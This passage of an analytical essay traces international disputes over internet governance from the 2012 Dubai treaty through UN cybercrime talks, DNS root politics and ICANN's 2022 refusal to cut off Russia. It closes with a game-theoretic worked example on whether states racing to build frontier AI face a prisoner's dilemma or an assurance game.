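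The final break came that evening, over whether states have a right of access to international telecommunication services. Delegates had agreed to mention states' human rights obligations in the preamble, and a group of African countries then moved to add this right. The idea went back to proposals from Sudan and Cuba, both under American sanctions, that no government should lose access to foreign websites. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* records opponents' reply that human rights belong to individuals. Iran called for a vote, and the amendment passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The ITU's account confirms the vote but does not give the count, which comes from observers, including the European digital rights network EDRi in *WCIT* (2012).

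Al Ghanim then declared the treaty approved. The United States announced that it would not sign, and Britain, Sweden and others followed. The next day, 89 states signed. Another 55 were entitled to sign but did not, though some of them had only asked for time to consult at home.

Observers disagreed about why the conference broke down. Pepper and Sharp blame the access clause above all, because it was unclear and arrived too late for delegations to consult their capitals. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics, blamed Resolution 3, the use of votes and an exaggerated American fear of the ITU. It pointed out that the refusing states had kept nearly everything they disliked out of the treaty and were treating "this massive victory" as a failure. That seems right on substance, since the access clause is a single sentence with no means of enforcement and the ITU cannot compel states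 to do anything. But governments that had just lost two late-night votes had some reason to wonder what the same majority would pass next time.

### States on the unexpected side

Most of the states that refused to sign were rich, unlike most of the signatories. But the ITU's list of signatories includes three members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies: Mexico, South Korea and Turkey. Brazil and Singapore also signed. South Korea had objected to putting human rights in the preamble, arguing that they belonged in the ITU's constitution.

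Kenya did not sign, although African states had proposed the access amendment. Its formal declaration begins "in signing the Final Acts", which suggests that the delegation had expected to sign when it wrote the declaration. Kenya had hosted the Internet Governance Forum in 2011 and may have felt some attachment to it, but Brazil, Egypt and Azerbaijan had also hosted it and all signed.

Costa Rica explained its refusal to sign in a declaration, praising the ITU's work on telecommunications but expressing concern about "the unrestricted use of the Internet" and the role of governments in controlling it. Colombia did not sign either, although its declaration, like Kenya's, opens as if the country were signing. Colombia added that only its express consent could bind it. Chile and Peru also refused, while most of Latin America signed.

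India backed the treaty and Resolution 3 at the conference, The Hindu reported, but then said it had to consult at home before signing. Its telecommunications minister, Kapil Sibal, wanted the cabinet to decide. India said it supported the "broad thrust" of the resolution, especially its recognition of companies and civil society, which American officials thought too weak.

Some governments changed position within hours. Egypt and Qatar were among the states that warned from the floor that they could not sign, according to LIRNEasia's *Who signed ITRs and who did not* (2012), yet both are on the official list of signatories. Armenia had joined Russia in a formal declaration but did not sign, and neither did Belarus, one of Russia's closest allies.

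### Brazil and India after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to disclose the agency's mass surveillance. Later reports showed that it had spied on the communications of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel. That December, although only Brazil had signed the Dubai treaty, the two countries led a General Assembly resolution on privacy in the digital age, which passed without a vote.

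After the disclosures, Rousseff worked with ICANN instead of moving towards Russia's position. Together they organised NETmundial, a meeting in São Paulo in April 2014 where governments, companies, engineers and civil society jointly drafted a statement. The US government had just promised to give up its oversight of the root, which made it easier for Brazil to work with ICANN. At the meeting's opening, Rousseff signed a Brazilian internet law that protected privacy and applied to foreign companies handling data collected in Brazil. She said there was "no opposition" between multilateral and multistakeholder governance (CircleID's *NETmundial Multistakeholder Statement Concludes Act One of 2014* (2014)).

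Intellectual Property Watch's *Consensus On Principles Difficult To Bake Into Two-Day NetMundial* (2014) reports that Russia again proposed a UN structure for internet governance. The final statement, read aloud at NETmundial's *Closing Session* (2014), was a non-binding contribution to other negotiations. The United States welcomed it. *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than “Rough Consensus”* (Ermert, 2014) reports that Russia, Cuba and India did not accept it. Civil society groups also dissented, but their objection was that the language against surveillance was too weak. Third World Network describes India's position more mildly, saying that the delegation needed to discuss the text at home first. India had given the same reason for not signing in Dubai.

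Brazil and India had swapped positions in sixteen months. *Swing States* (2015), a working paper from the Dutch government's scientific council (WRR), distinguishes both countries from Russia and China. All four challenged American leadership of the internet, but Brazil and India were much more attached to free expression. India moved again in June 2015, when its communications minister endorsed the multistakeholder approach at an ICANN meeting.

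The wider split also eased. In late 2014, 150 states, including the United States, Russia, China, Colombia and Costa Rica, signed the final acts of the ITU's main four-yearly conference in Busan, South Korea. Those acts dealt mostly with the organisation's own policies and management, so signing them was a smaller concession than signing the Dubai treaty would have been. Still, the states that had refused the Dubai treaty remained in the ITU.

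### Two resolutions on cyber security

The next large dispute was over how states should behave when they attack or defend computer networks. Small groups of government experts had discussed this at the UN since 2004. One group agreed on eleven voluntary norms in 2015, but the next ended in 2017 without a report.

In 2018 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions to continue the talks. Russia's, which passed by 119 votes to 46 with 14 abstentions, opened them to every UN member. The American one, which passed by 138 to 12 with 16 abstentions, set up another group of experts, with 25 countries. Western governments complained that the Russian text quoted the 2015 norms selectively and mixed them with other material, much as Sweden had complained in Dubai about the Tunis Agenda.

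At least 64 states must have voted for both resolutions, since the UN has 193 members and the resolutions received 119 and 138 votes. India was one of them. These states apparently cared less about choosing between Moscow and Washington than about having somewhere to talk. A small country had little chance of a seat among 25 experts but was assured one in a meeting of all members, and it could reasonably want the experts' work to continue as well.

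Each group agreed on a report in 2021. The United States and Russia then sponsored a joint resolution to continue the talks in a single group, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote that December. Russia invaded Ukraine less than three months later. The talks became bitter, but in July 2025 they ended with an agreed report and a plan for a permanent successor.

### From the Budapest Convention to a UN treaty

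States had a practical reason to cooperate against cybercrime, since a thief in one country can rob a bank in another. The first treaty on it was the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa helped draft it. The Tunis Agenda mentions it among "regional initiatives", an early sign of the later objection that countries that had no part in writing the convention could join only by accepting it as it stood.

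Russia, a member of the Council of Europe until 2022, never signed the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. It objected especially to Article 32, which lets police in one member state obtain data stored in another without that state's permission, if someone with lawful authority over the data agrees. Supporters of the article see it as a quick way to collect evidence before it disappears, but Russia saw it as a violation of its sovereignty.

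In December 2019 Russia won a General Assembly vote to begin work on a UN cybercrime treaty, by 79 to 60 with 33 abstentions. India voted in favour. The United States and the EU voted against, because they thought the Budapest Convention was enough and feared that a new treaty would help governments punish dissent. But they took part in the negotiations, and the final text is much closer to the Budapest Convention than to Russia's 2021 draft.

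Iran tried to remove several human rights provisions from the treaty at the last session, in August 2024. One of them bars any reading of the treaty that would permit the suppression of human rights or fundamental freedoms. The attempt to delete it failed by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions, and Russia and India were among those voting for deletion. The General Assembly adopted the whole convention without a vote on 24 December 2024.

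Critics think the treaty's safeguards are too weak for the powers it grants. Governments may ask one another for electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of four years or more, which in some countries includes criticising the ruler. *The battle for the internet*, published in The Strategist by an Australian security think tank, counts the treaty among Russia's and China's gains at the UN. Human rights groups opposed the treaty, as did large technology companies, which usually side with Washington in these disputes.

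Russia and China signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi in October 2025, and so did Britain and the EU, which had been in the opposing camp in earlier disputes. The United States did not sign there, although it had joined the consensus on the treaty under President Biden. Brazil, once a critic of the Budapest Convention, had joined that treaty in 2022 and signed the new one as well.

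### What predicted a state's side

| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | Tunis Agenda | Consensus |
| 13 December 2012 | States' right of access to telecommunication services (Dubai) | 77 for, 33 against, 8 abstentions |
| 14 December 2012 | Revised telecommunication treaty (Dubai) | 89 signed, 55 did not |
| 5 December 2018 | Russian resolution on cyber security, 73/27 | 119 for, 46 against, 14 abstentions |
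| 22 December 2018 | American resolution on cyber security, 73/266 | 138 for, 12 against, 16 abstentions |
| 27 December 2019 | Start of work on a UN cybercrime treaty, 74/247 | 79 for, 60 against, 33 abstentions |
| August 2024 | Iran's motion to delete a human rights safeguard | 23 for, 102 against, 26 abstentions |
| 24 December 2024 | UN cybercrime convention | Adopted without a vote |
| December 2025 | Twenty-year review of WSIS | Consensus |

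A state's political system largely predicted whether it signed the Dubai treaty, except among flawed democracies. *Beyond Dubai* (Aguerre, 2013) groups states by the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy ranking and reports that only 9% of full democracies signed, compared with 91.4% of authoritarian states and 81.5% of "hybrid regimes", which rank between the two. Among flawed democracies, including India and Brazil, 51.2% signed, so the ranking predicted their decisions no better than chance.

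Aguerre argues that most Latin American governments signed the treaty "in spite of the Internet", for the sake of its other provisions. These covered mobile roaming charges, fibre-optic links for landlocked countries and access for people with disabilities. About 24% of people in developing countries were online at the time, against 70% in developed ones, so telephones were the more pressing subject. This explains Latin America's signatures better than a wish to control the internet, since most of these governments took part in multistakeholder bodies and had no record of isolating their national networks. It doesn't explain why Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru gave up the same benefits by not signing.

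Membership of Western organisations predicted whether a state would sign the treaty about as well as democracy did. Of the 33 OECD members that came to Dubai, 30 did not sign, and no EU member signed. The prospect of joining the EU also mattered. Albania and Montenegro declared that if they signed, they would apply the treaty only where it did not contradict EU law. Neither signed, and nor did Serbia, but Turkey, also an EU candidate, did.

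The best-known attempt to identify the states in the middle is *Tipping the Scale* (2014), by Tim Maurer and Robert Morgus. New America's *Visualizing Swing States in the Global Internet Governance Debate* (2014) describes the method. Maurer and Morgus set aside, with a few exceptions, two groups that had behaved as expected: members of the EU, the OECD or the Freedom Online Coalition that rejected the treaty, and authoritarian or "not free" states that supported it. The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that have promised to defend human rights online. They also left out the least developed countries and those with fewer than two million people, on the assumption that such states could not sway a global debate. They ended with 30 swing states:

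- Thirteen had opposed the treaty without belonging to any of the three organisations. Kenya, Costa Rica, Colombia and India are all in this group.
- Five had signed although they belonged to one of them: Mexico, South Korea, Turkey, Ghana and Tunisia.
- Twelve more, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, came from a ranking on such things as internet access, civil society and international cooperation.

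Maurer and Morgus's list of swing states was useful to diplomats who needed to know whom to persuade, and the later behaviour of Brazil and India supports it. But the list is a weak test of what determines a state's side. Maurer and Morgus used the Dubai outcome to choose the swing states, so the same outcome cannot confirm their choice. A state could also have signed because it wanted cheaper phone calls, and a single signature doesn't show whether that was the reason or whether the state had a view about who should govern the internet.

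New America's 2018 *Digital Deciders Methodology* scores countries on their internet policies, political values, participation in internet diplomacy, international influence and reliance on the internet. It puts 50 states in the middle category, compared with 30 in an earlier count, but the increase does not show that the middle had grown, because the criteria had changed.

Other scholars have emphasized the two poles more. In a 2020 article, Daniëlle Flonk, Markus Jachtenfuchs and Anke Obendiek described a liberal sphere and a sovereigntist one that challenged it at WSIS, in Dubai, in the expert talks on cyber security and over the Budapest Convention. They found that the challengers had tried hard to create new institutions but that the existing order was still in place. This division into two spheres fits the leaders of each camp, who took predictable positions for two decades, but is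 less helpful for understanding the 64 or more states that voted for both resolutions in 2018.

The timing of votes also seems to have mattered. In 2018 and 2019, governments voted on whether to start talks. Those that lost could still influence the negotiations, both of which ended without a vote. In Dubai, the vote came on the second-to-last night, when the losing side could do little except refuse to sign.

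### Western claims to sovereignty

Governments in both camps wanted some control over the internet. Even in 2012, the Internet Governance Project listed British web filtering and EU data retention rules as forms of state power that opponents of the ITU tended to overlook. When Russia signed in Dubai, it declared the internet part of each country's national infrastructure and reserved the right to secure its "national Internet segment". That language alarmed Western governments, but over the following decade they made several sovereignty claims of their own.

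The EU's data protection law has applied since 2018 to foreign companies that serve people in Europe. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, both online and on television. European leaders adopted the phrase "digital sovereignty" around 2020, and all 27 member states endorsed it in the Berlin declaration of 2025.

The United States used the word "sovereignty" less but acted in similar ways. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American courts order American providers to hand over data they hold abroad. In 2023 Washington withdrew its support for proposed trade rules that would have protected cross-border data flows and limited requirements to store data locally. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. By September 2026 the United States was urging the G20 to "preserve national sovereignty"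 over AI.

These claims differ. Courts can review the EU's data protection decisions, and the EU does not imprison people for reading Russian websites. But each claim asserts a government's authority over a network that crosses its borders, and China and Russia can now cite Western practice to defend their own. The old division between a "free and open" camp and a sovereigntist one therefore describes what governments wanted from the UN better than their conduct at home.

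### The twenty-year review

The UN reviewed the results of WSIS in 2025, twenty years after Tunis. The negotiations were led by the ambassadors of Kenya and Albania, both of which had been on Maurer and Morgus's list of swing states. The Strategist warned during the talks that the UN might "legitimise digital authoritarianism on a global scale", since Russia and China had been gaining influence there. GDRC (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, was less pessimistic. In comments submitted in October, it supported the first draft's entire human rights section, which was based on states' existing obligations under international law.

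The General Assembly adopted the outcome by consensus in December 2025. Governments that had disagreed over the Tunis text in Dubai agreed to make the Internet Governance Forum, which had depended on periodic renewal, a permanent part of the UN. The Forum still cannot make binding decisions, which is probably the main reason the United States, Russia and China could all accept the change.

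## Internet coordination that survived

Despite these disputes, the internet still works as one network connecting Moscow, Beijing and Chicago in 2026. But people in those cities cannot open all the same pages, and some other kinds of cooperation between their countries have ended.

### How a name lookup works

Suppose someone in Kenya wants to read a page at www.example.ru. Networks deliver data to numerical addresses, so the reader's computer must first find the number that goes with the name:

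1. The computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names and usually belongs to the reader's internet provider.
2. The resolver sends a query to a root server, which returns the addresses of the servers for .ru.
3. A .ru server returns the addresses of the servers that hold the records for example.ru.
4. One of those servers returns the website's numerical address, and the resolver passes it to the computer.
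5. The computer connects to that address.

The root lists roughly 1,400 domain endings, such as .ru, and contains nothing about individual websites. According to RIPE NCC (2022), the address registry for Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia, 12 independent organisations run the 13 root servers. Each server has copies around the world, including in Russia and China. Resolvers also store the answers they receive, so most lookups never reach a root server. They can store the root's entry for .ru for up to two days, so if someone deleted .ru from the root, Russian sites would disappear over about two days rather than at once.

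### What two roots would do

An exact copy of the root does no harm, and some networks keep one to speed up lookups. Trouble starts when two roots give different answers. Suppose two rival states each run a root, and the roots list different operators for .ru:

| Action | User on root A | User on root B |
|---|---|---|
| Open a Russian bank's website | The bank's site | Another site, or an error |
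| Send email to the bank | The bank receives it | Whoever holds the name under root B may receive it |
| Follow a link with an ending that only root A lists | The page opens | An error |

Software could not resolve this conflict. The *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000), from the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of engineers that advises the IETF, explains that a resolver accepts the first answer it gets and cannot discover that a conflicting one exists. The padlock in a browser would not reliably help either, because the companies that issue security certificates usually check only that an applicant controls a name. Two companies using different roots could therefore certify different owners of the same name.

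Even rivals who wanted to share a domain ending would have to cooperate. In the board's example, one authority takes all names with an odd number of characters and another takes those with an even number. This would work only because both had accepted the same rules, and the result would again be one common system.

The need for a single root does not determine who should run it. At Tunis, the critics of the United States wanted to change who supervised the root, not to create a second one.

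### Filtering without leaving

A state can block a page without changing the root. It can order providers to make their resolvers return a false address, or none, and it can discard data sent to particular IP addresses. It can also inspect the start of each connection, where the site's name usually appears unencrypted, and cut connections to forbidden sites. China's Great Firewall uses all of these methods.

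A site that China blocks keeps its name and address, and people elsewhere can still open it. Censors also benefit from the common naming system, since a blocklist of names is only useful if each name leads to the same site everywhere. Many European internet providers enforced the EU's 2022 ban on RT and Sputnik by returning false answers, or none, to DNS lookups for the banned sites.

National internet filters sometimes affect users in other countries. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telecom company tried to block YouTube at home by announcing a false route to its addresses. The announcement spread to networks abroad, and much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours. In 2010 some users in Chile and the United States got forged Chinese DNS answers for Facebook and Twitter because their queries had reached a root server copy in Beijing. The Swedish operator of that server withdrew the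 Beijing copy from the global network. In both cases network operators contained the damage without needing a government decision.

### The end of American oversight

Until 2016, ICANN checked every requested change to the root, the US Commerce Department approved it, and Verisign, an American company, edited the master file and distributed it. The dispute at Tunis was over the department's power of approval, which was mostly a formality.

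The US government had planned since 1998 to give up this role. Milton Mueller, who heads the Internet Governance Project, took part in the long argument over it. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, he explains that the government kept the role because few people trusted ICANN, which had abolished its public board elections after voters chose some of its critics. He thinks the Dubai conference changed American minds, because other governments there kept pointing out that one government oversaw a supposedly private system. Snowden's disclosures added to the pressure, although the surveillance had not depended on American control of the root.

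In March 2014 the Commerce Department offered to step aside, provided no government or intergovernmental body took its place. The process that followed is called the IANA transition, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, the old name for the work of maintaining the root and related lists. The final plan removed the department's approval step and gave representatives of companies, engineers, users and governments joint power to dismiss ICANN's directors and reject its budget.

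Senator Ted Cruz argued that President Obama was giving control of the internet to Russia and China by letting the US government's contract with ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, expire. Four states sued to stop the transition, but a federal judge refused to intervene, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016. Name lookups went on as before, and neither Russia nor China has gained control of the domain name system's root since.

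Mueller argues in his book on the transition that private governance has insulated the registries from geopolitical struggles, according to the Internet Governance Project's *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025). He campaigned for this model. The insulation is only partial, because ICANN remains a California corporation under American law. Two months before the contract lapsed, an appeals court in Washington refused to let victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran seize .ir, the country's internet domain. The judges reasoned that a seizure would harm people who had no part in the case, but they did not rule that national domains are beyond the reach of American courts.

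Names that end in .com are more exposed to US seizure because Verisign runs .com from Virginia. In June 2021 US authorities seized presstv.com, the address of an Iranian state broadcaster, but the broadcaster carried on under Iran's own ending, .ir. Laura DeNardis had argued in *The Global War for Internet Governance* (2014) that governments increasingly use technical infrastructure to settle disputes about content. The seizure supports her argument, though the United States left .ir alone.

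### Russia's sovereign internet law

Russia did not want to rely on that restraint. Its sovereign internet law, which took effect in November 2019, requires internet providers to install equipment for tracking, filtering and rerouting traffic. It also provides for a national copy of the domain name system, so that lookups inside Russia could continue if foreign servers stopped responding.

Russian officials announced a successful test in December 2019 but published little evidence. An overnight test in July 2023 made some foreign sites hard to reach for a few hours. In December 2024, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign services for about a day. None of these tests shows that Russia's whole internet could work for long on its own.

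It is doubtful that the failure of .ru on 30 January 2024 was a further test of isolation, although *Reflecting on the Internet community's response to the Ukraine invasion*, from DNSRF, a research group that studies the domain name system, counts it as one. The Russian registry blamed a fault in the software that creates digital signatures for .ru. Such a fault would cause failures in Russia and abroad, as happened, whereas a test of isolation should have left Russian sites working within Russia.

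Russia has used the new equipment mainly for censorship. When it slowed Twitter in March 2021, it targeted every domain name containing "t.co", Twitter's short address, so it also slowed microsoft.com. It blocked Facebook and Twitter within days of invading Ukraine in 2022. Since 2025 regional authorities have often cut off mobile internet, citing Ukrainian drones, and during some of these shutdowns phones could reach only approved sites. Those sites still use the common names and protocols, but that is of little use to people who can reach almost nothing else.

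### The "New IP" proposal

In September 2019, Huawei, two Chinese state telecom operators and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU develop a new set of protocols called "New IP". Huawei's engineers argued that the existing internet protocol could not guarantee the speed and timing that holograms or remote surgery would need, or easily connect the many types of network they expected in future.

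The IETF replied that engineers could extend the existing protocols to meet these needs, and that a parallel set would make networks less compatible. Western governments feared that New IP would build state control into the network itself and move the writing of standards from the IETF to the ITU. Press reports described a possible command to cut off an address, though the published outlines were too vague to show how it would work.

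The ITU's members had not agreed to start the work by the end of 2020, and parts of the idea later reappeared under other names. Meanwhile, China moved hundreds of millions of users to IPv6, the IETF's replacement for the older address system. Its government kept investing in this common standard even though it evidently wanted more influence over the next one.

### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to impose "strict sanctions" on Russia (Fedorov (2022)). Ukraine also wrote to RIPE NCC. DNSRF and RIPE NCC describe what the requests would probably have done:

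| Request | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Remove .ru, .рф and .su from the root | Sites under those endings would become unreachable, including those of independent Russian media |
| Revoke the sites' security certificates | Browsers would warn users away, and anyone who ignored the warning would be easier to spy on |
| Shut down root server copies in Russia | Russian lookups would be slower |
| Withdraw Russian networks' addresses | Traffic would change little at first, but it would be harder to tell who was using an address |

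Removing .ru from the root might have hurt the Russian government least. With a national copy of the old root, people in Russia could have kept using .ru while the rest of the world lost access to it.

ICANN refused Ukraine's request on 2 March. Its president, Göran Marby, wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its job was to keep the workings of the internet from becoming political, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*. The refusal was also consistent with the Tunis Agenda, which told countries to stay out of decisions about one another's country-code domains.

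RIPE NCC refused eight days later. Neither its members' policies nor Dutch law gave it a mandate to act alone. It also argued that network operators rely on its records to decide whose traffic to block, so deleting the Russian entries would make it harder to defend against Russian attacks. It promised that Ukrainian networks would not lose their addresses if they could not pay their bills.

Mueller supported sanctions on Russia but opposed these requests. In CircleID's *ICANN, Ukraine and Leveraging Internet Identifiers* (2022), he argued that ICANN would lose its independence if its staff could delete a country's domain in response to an emergency. Ukrainian networks could already block Russian traffic themselves. A post on NANOG, the network operators' mailing list (2022), also argued that a national domain belongs to the country's internet users, not its government.

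Others in the industry were less willing to stay neutral. CircleID's *Creating a Russian No Cyber Zone* (2022) accused ICANN and RIPE NCC of protecting their monopolies. The head of the Dutch registry wrote in SIDN's *War and the internet* that "neutrality is not an option now", but he backed a voluntary blocklist of Russian military and propaganda sites, which would not have changed the root. ICANN and RIPE NCC did have positions to protect, but that does not make their arguments wrong, and even many people who wanted to act against Russia preferred to do it some other way.

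Commercial networks were free to stop serving Russia, and the large American carriers Cogent and Lumen did. But *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (2022), a study of the points where networks connect, found little damage to Russia's connections, partly because Russian networks had many other carriers to choose from. A carrier's departure is mostly symbolic when others can take its place, but nothing could easily have replaced .ru's entry in the common root.

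### Data rules that diverged

States have agreed much less about what companies may do with data than about how networks deliver it. Since September 2015 Russia has required companies to store Russians' personal data in Russia, and in 2016 it blocked LinkedIn for not complying. China imposed a similar rule on operators of critical infrastructure in 2017, and Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a Chinese partner the next year. Data localisation gives a government easier access to the data and makes foreign companies pay for extra servers, but those servers still use the common addresses and protocols.

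The EU and the United States have also struggled to agree, though they are allies. Under EU law, companies may send personal data abroad only if it stays adequately protected there. Courts have twice struck down the arrangement that was supposed to ensure this:

| Arrangement | Adopted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | 2000 | The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in October 2015 |
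| Privacy Shield | 2016 | The same court struck it down in July 2020 |
| Data Privacy Framework | 2023 | A lower EU court upheld it in September 2025, and the challenger appealed |

Complaints by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems led to both defeats. The court objected that American intelligence agencies could collect Europeans' data too freely, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge this. Governments on both sides wanted the transfers to continue, but a secure agreement would require the United States to limit its surveillance or the EU to weaken a fundamental right, and neither has gone far enough to settle the matter.

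Most transfers continued anyway. After each ruling, companies relied on standard contracts that promised to protect the data, though this carried some legal risk. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for such transfers. Governments could probably tolerate repeated legal failure because it seldom interrupted service.

### Security cooperation that broke

Teams that respond to cyberattacks depend on trust more than on shared technology. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, connects more than 600 of them. In March 2022 it suspended its Russian and Belarusian members.

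Serge Droz, then a director of FIRST, opposed the result but explained in *Global Incident Response* (2022) that sanctions forced the decision. The sanctions restricted exports of technology to Russia, and lawyers thought even a sample of malicious software might count as technology. Droz compared incident response to medical supplies, which sanctions usually exempt.

An earlier attack shows why the contacts matter. In 2011 someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of security certificates, and used false certificates to impersonate sites such as Gmail. A user in Iran noticed a browser warning and posted about it online. The German national team saw the post and alerted its Dutch counterpart, which worked with Google, Microsoft and the browser maker Mozilla. They had no contract and relied on working relationships. Most of the victims were in Iran, but American sanctions left Western teams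 afraid to talk to Iranians.

The Russian security company Kaspersky (2022) said its suspension from FIRST was damaging to trust among experts. Kaspersky had a commercial interest in staying, but Droz thought Western teams would lose out too, because he considered Kaspersky the only major antivirus company that investigated American state hacking. In August 2026, a second network, TF-CSIRT, still listed the accreditation of the Russian team RU-CERT as suspended.

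The damage extends beyond Russia. Dominioni and Hinkel (2025) consulted national incident-response teams from 12 countries, including Russia and the Netherlands, for *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, a brief for the UN's disarmament research institute. They describe a lack of trust as a systemic problem. Some teams share information only in return for something, or help only when an attack is spreading to their own networks. All UN members have endorsed a voluntary norm against attacking such teams, but it does not require the teams to help one another.

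Some police cooperation between Russia and the United States continued in 2022, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. That January, Russian security services arrested members of the REvil ransomware group after an American request. By April, a Russian official was complaining that Washington had closed the two countries' channel on cyber security.

### Why the names and numbers lasted

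No major state has left the global internet, and the best explanation is that both the departing state and everyone else would lose from a split. Mueller's *Will the Internet Fragment?* (2017) argued that states mostly want to align control of the internet with their borders rather than build separate networks, which would lose the benefits of reaching everyone else. Russia has behaved this way, building and testing some of the means to leave but staying even after the sanctions of 2022. A policy network at the Internet Governance Forum has since distinguished fragmentation of the technical system from fragmentation of what users can see. There is far more evidence of the second kind in Russia and China.

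But cooperation between response teams also helps both sides, and the prospect of mutual loss did not save it. The timing of the loss seems to matter. If a country adopted a conflicting root, its own businesses would start losing email and customers within days, whereas if response teams stop talking, the harm comes later, in an attack that few people will ever know someone might have stopped.

States also have less reason to leave the common network because they can control content within it. China can keep its people off Facebook and still sell to the world through the network, and the EU could ban RT without asking ICANN for anything. If the common protocols had made censorship impossible, Beijing would have had a much stronger reason to build its own. This explains China and Russia well, but not ICANN's refusal to help Ukraine, which was the operator's decision.

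Mueller gives much of the credit to non-state operators. The events of 2022 support him only in part:

| Body | Who belongs to it or runs it | Treatment of Russia in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Non-profit with a multistakeholder structure | Kept .ru in the root |
| RIPE NCC | Network operators | Kept Russian addresses in the registry |
| FIRST | Incident response teams | Suspended Russian members |
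| CENTR | European domain registries | Suspended the Russian registry |
| CEPT | European governments' telecom and postal authorities | Suspended Russia and Belarus |

CEPT is the only intergovernmental body in the table, and its members approved the suspension with 34 in favour and one abstention, according to Access Partnership's *CEPT Suspends Membership of Russian Federation and Belarus* (2022). Governments in charge of the root might have done the same, although CENTR and FIRST, which are not intergovernmental, also suspended Russians. CENTR (2022) said it had to safeguard trust among its members, while the Russian registry, the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ (2022), replied that its suspension had no effect on how .ru worked. CENTR was therefore free to make a political statement in a way that ICANN was not.

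A narrow mandate helps an operator refuse a request. ICANN and RIPE NCC could both answer that punishing a country was not their job, and they had written rules to cite. A mandate gives much less protection against legal requirements. FIRST's task was also narrow, but sanctions overrode it. RIPE NCC had to freeze some members' registrations under EU sanctions, which stopped those members from transferring addresses or getting more.

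The role of American power is harder to assess. The root did not become less stable after Washington gave up formal control in 2016, which suggests that this control was not what held the system together. But American restraint still matters. In April 2022 the US Treasury exempted many internet services, including domain name registration, from its sanctions on Russia, so ICANN did not face the conflict with the law that FIRST did. DNSRF praises ICANN's refusal but worries that a single board has the power to split the root. Mueller responds that ICANN's rules do not allow its leaders to act alone, but those rules have never been tested by an American order to remove a country.

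## Whether frontier AI safety is a similar problem

The internet kept a single system of names and numbers largely because a state that left it would soon have hurt itself. An agreement on frontier AI might lack that protection, since a state that broke a limit on development could end up better off. Game theorists study such choices with simple models in which two players each have two options.

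### Three kinds of game

In a coordination game, all players gain by making the same choice. It matters little whether a country drives on the left or the right, but everyone on the same road has to agree. Once they do, nobody has a reason to cheat. Choosing a domain name root is a coordination game.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had. Two fishing fleets might promise to limit their catch, but each would earn more by breaking the promise, so the promise alone will not protect the fish.

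In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each player wants to cooperate if the other will. Two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Neither wants to leave the hunt if the other stays, but a hunter who expects the other to leave should take the hare.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI systems, treats setting standards as a coordination game, adopting safe practices as a stag hunt, and capability races as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, "AI safety" covers several different problems, and agreement on one is little evidence that agreement on the others is possible. It is disputed, though, whether races are a prisoner's dilemma, because that depends on how dangerous racing is.

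### A worked example

Suppose two rival states can each race to build more powerful AI or hold back until safety methods catch up. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. The numbers are invented and stand for everything a government values, including wealth and security.

Racing can also cause a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by 20. The probability of catastrophe is p if one state races and q if both do. The expected payoff is therefore 4 − 20p for a lone racer, −20p for the state it leaves behind, and 1 − 20q for each state if both race.

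| What a state can expect if... | No risk | p = 0.02, q = 0.03 | p = 0.10, q = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| it races alone | 4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| it holds back and the other races | 0 | −0.4 | −2 |
| both race | 1 | 0.4 | −1.4 |

With no risk or a low one, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At the higher risk, it becomes an assurance game. A lone racer gets only 2, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. A state that expects its rival to race should still race, because racing then yields −1.4 and holding back yields −2.

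The change comes at p = 0.05, where racing alone yields exactly 3. Just above that point, restraint is possible but fragile. If p is 0.06 and q is 0.07, a state should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will. If p is 0.10 and q is 0.12, that threshold falls to 37.5%.

The better choice also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. In the right-hand column it adds two percentage points, so a state gives up little safety by joining the race. If each racer independently carried a 10% risk, q would be 0.19 and two racers would each have an expected payoff of −2.8. Holding back would then be better even if the rival raced.

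Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, finds the same pattern and illustrates it with two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well too, because if the house is going to burn down, it will do so anyway. The common argument that a rival will build dangerous AI regardless has this form, and it is much weaker if a second racer adds a lot of risk. Conitzer also finds it odd that the tenants would light candles when the obvious default is not to. One explanation is that they got into the habit when the candles were small.

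### Do the published models agree?

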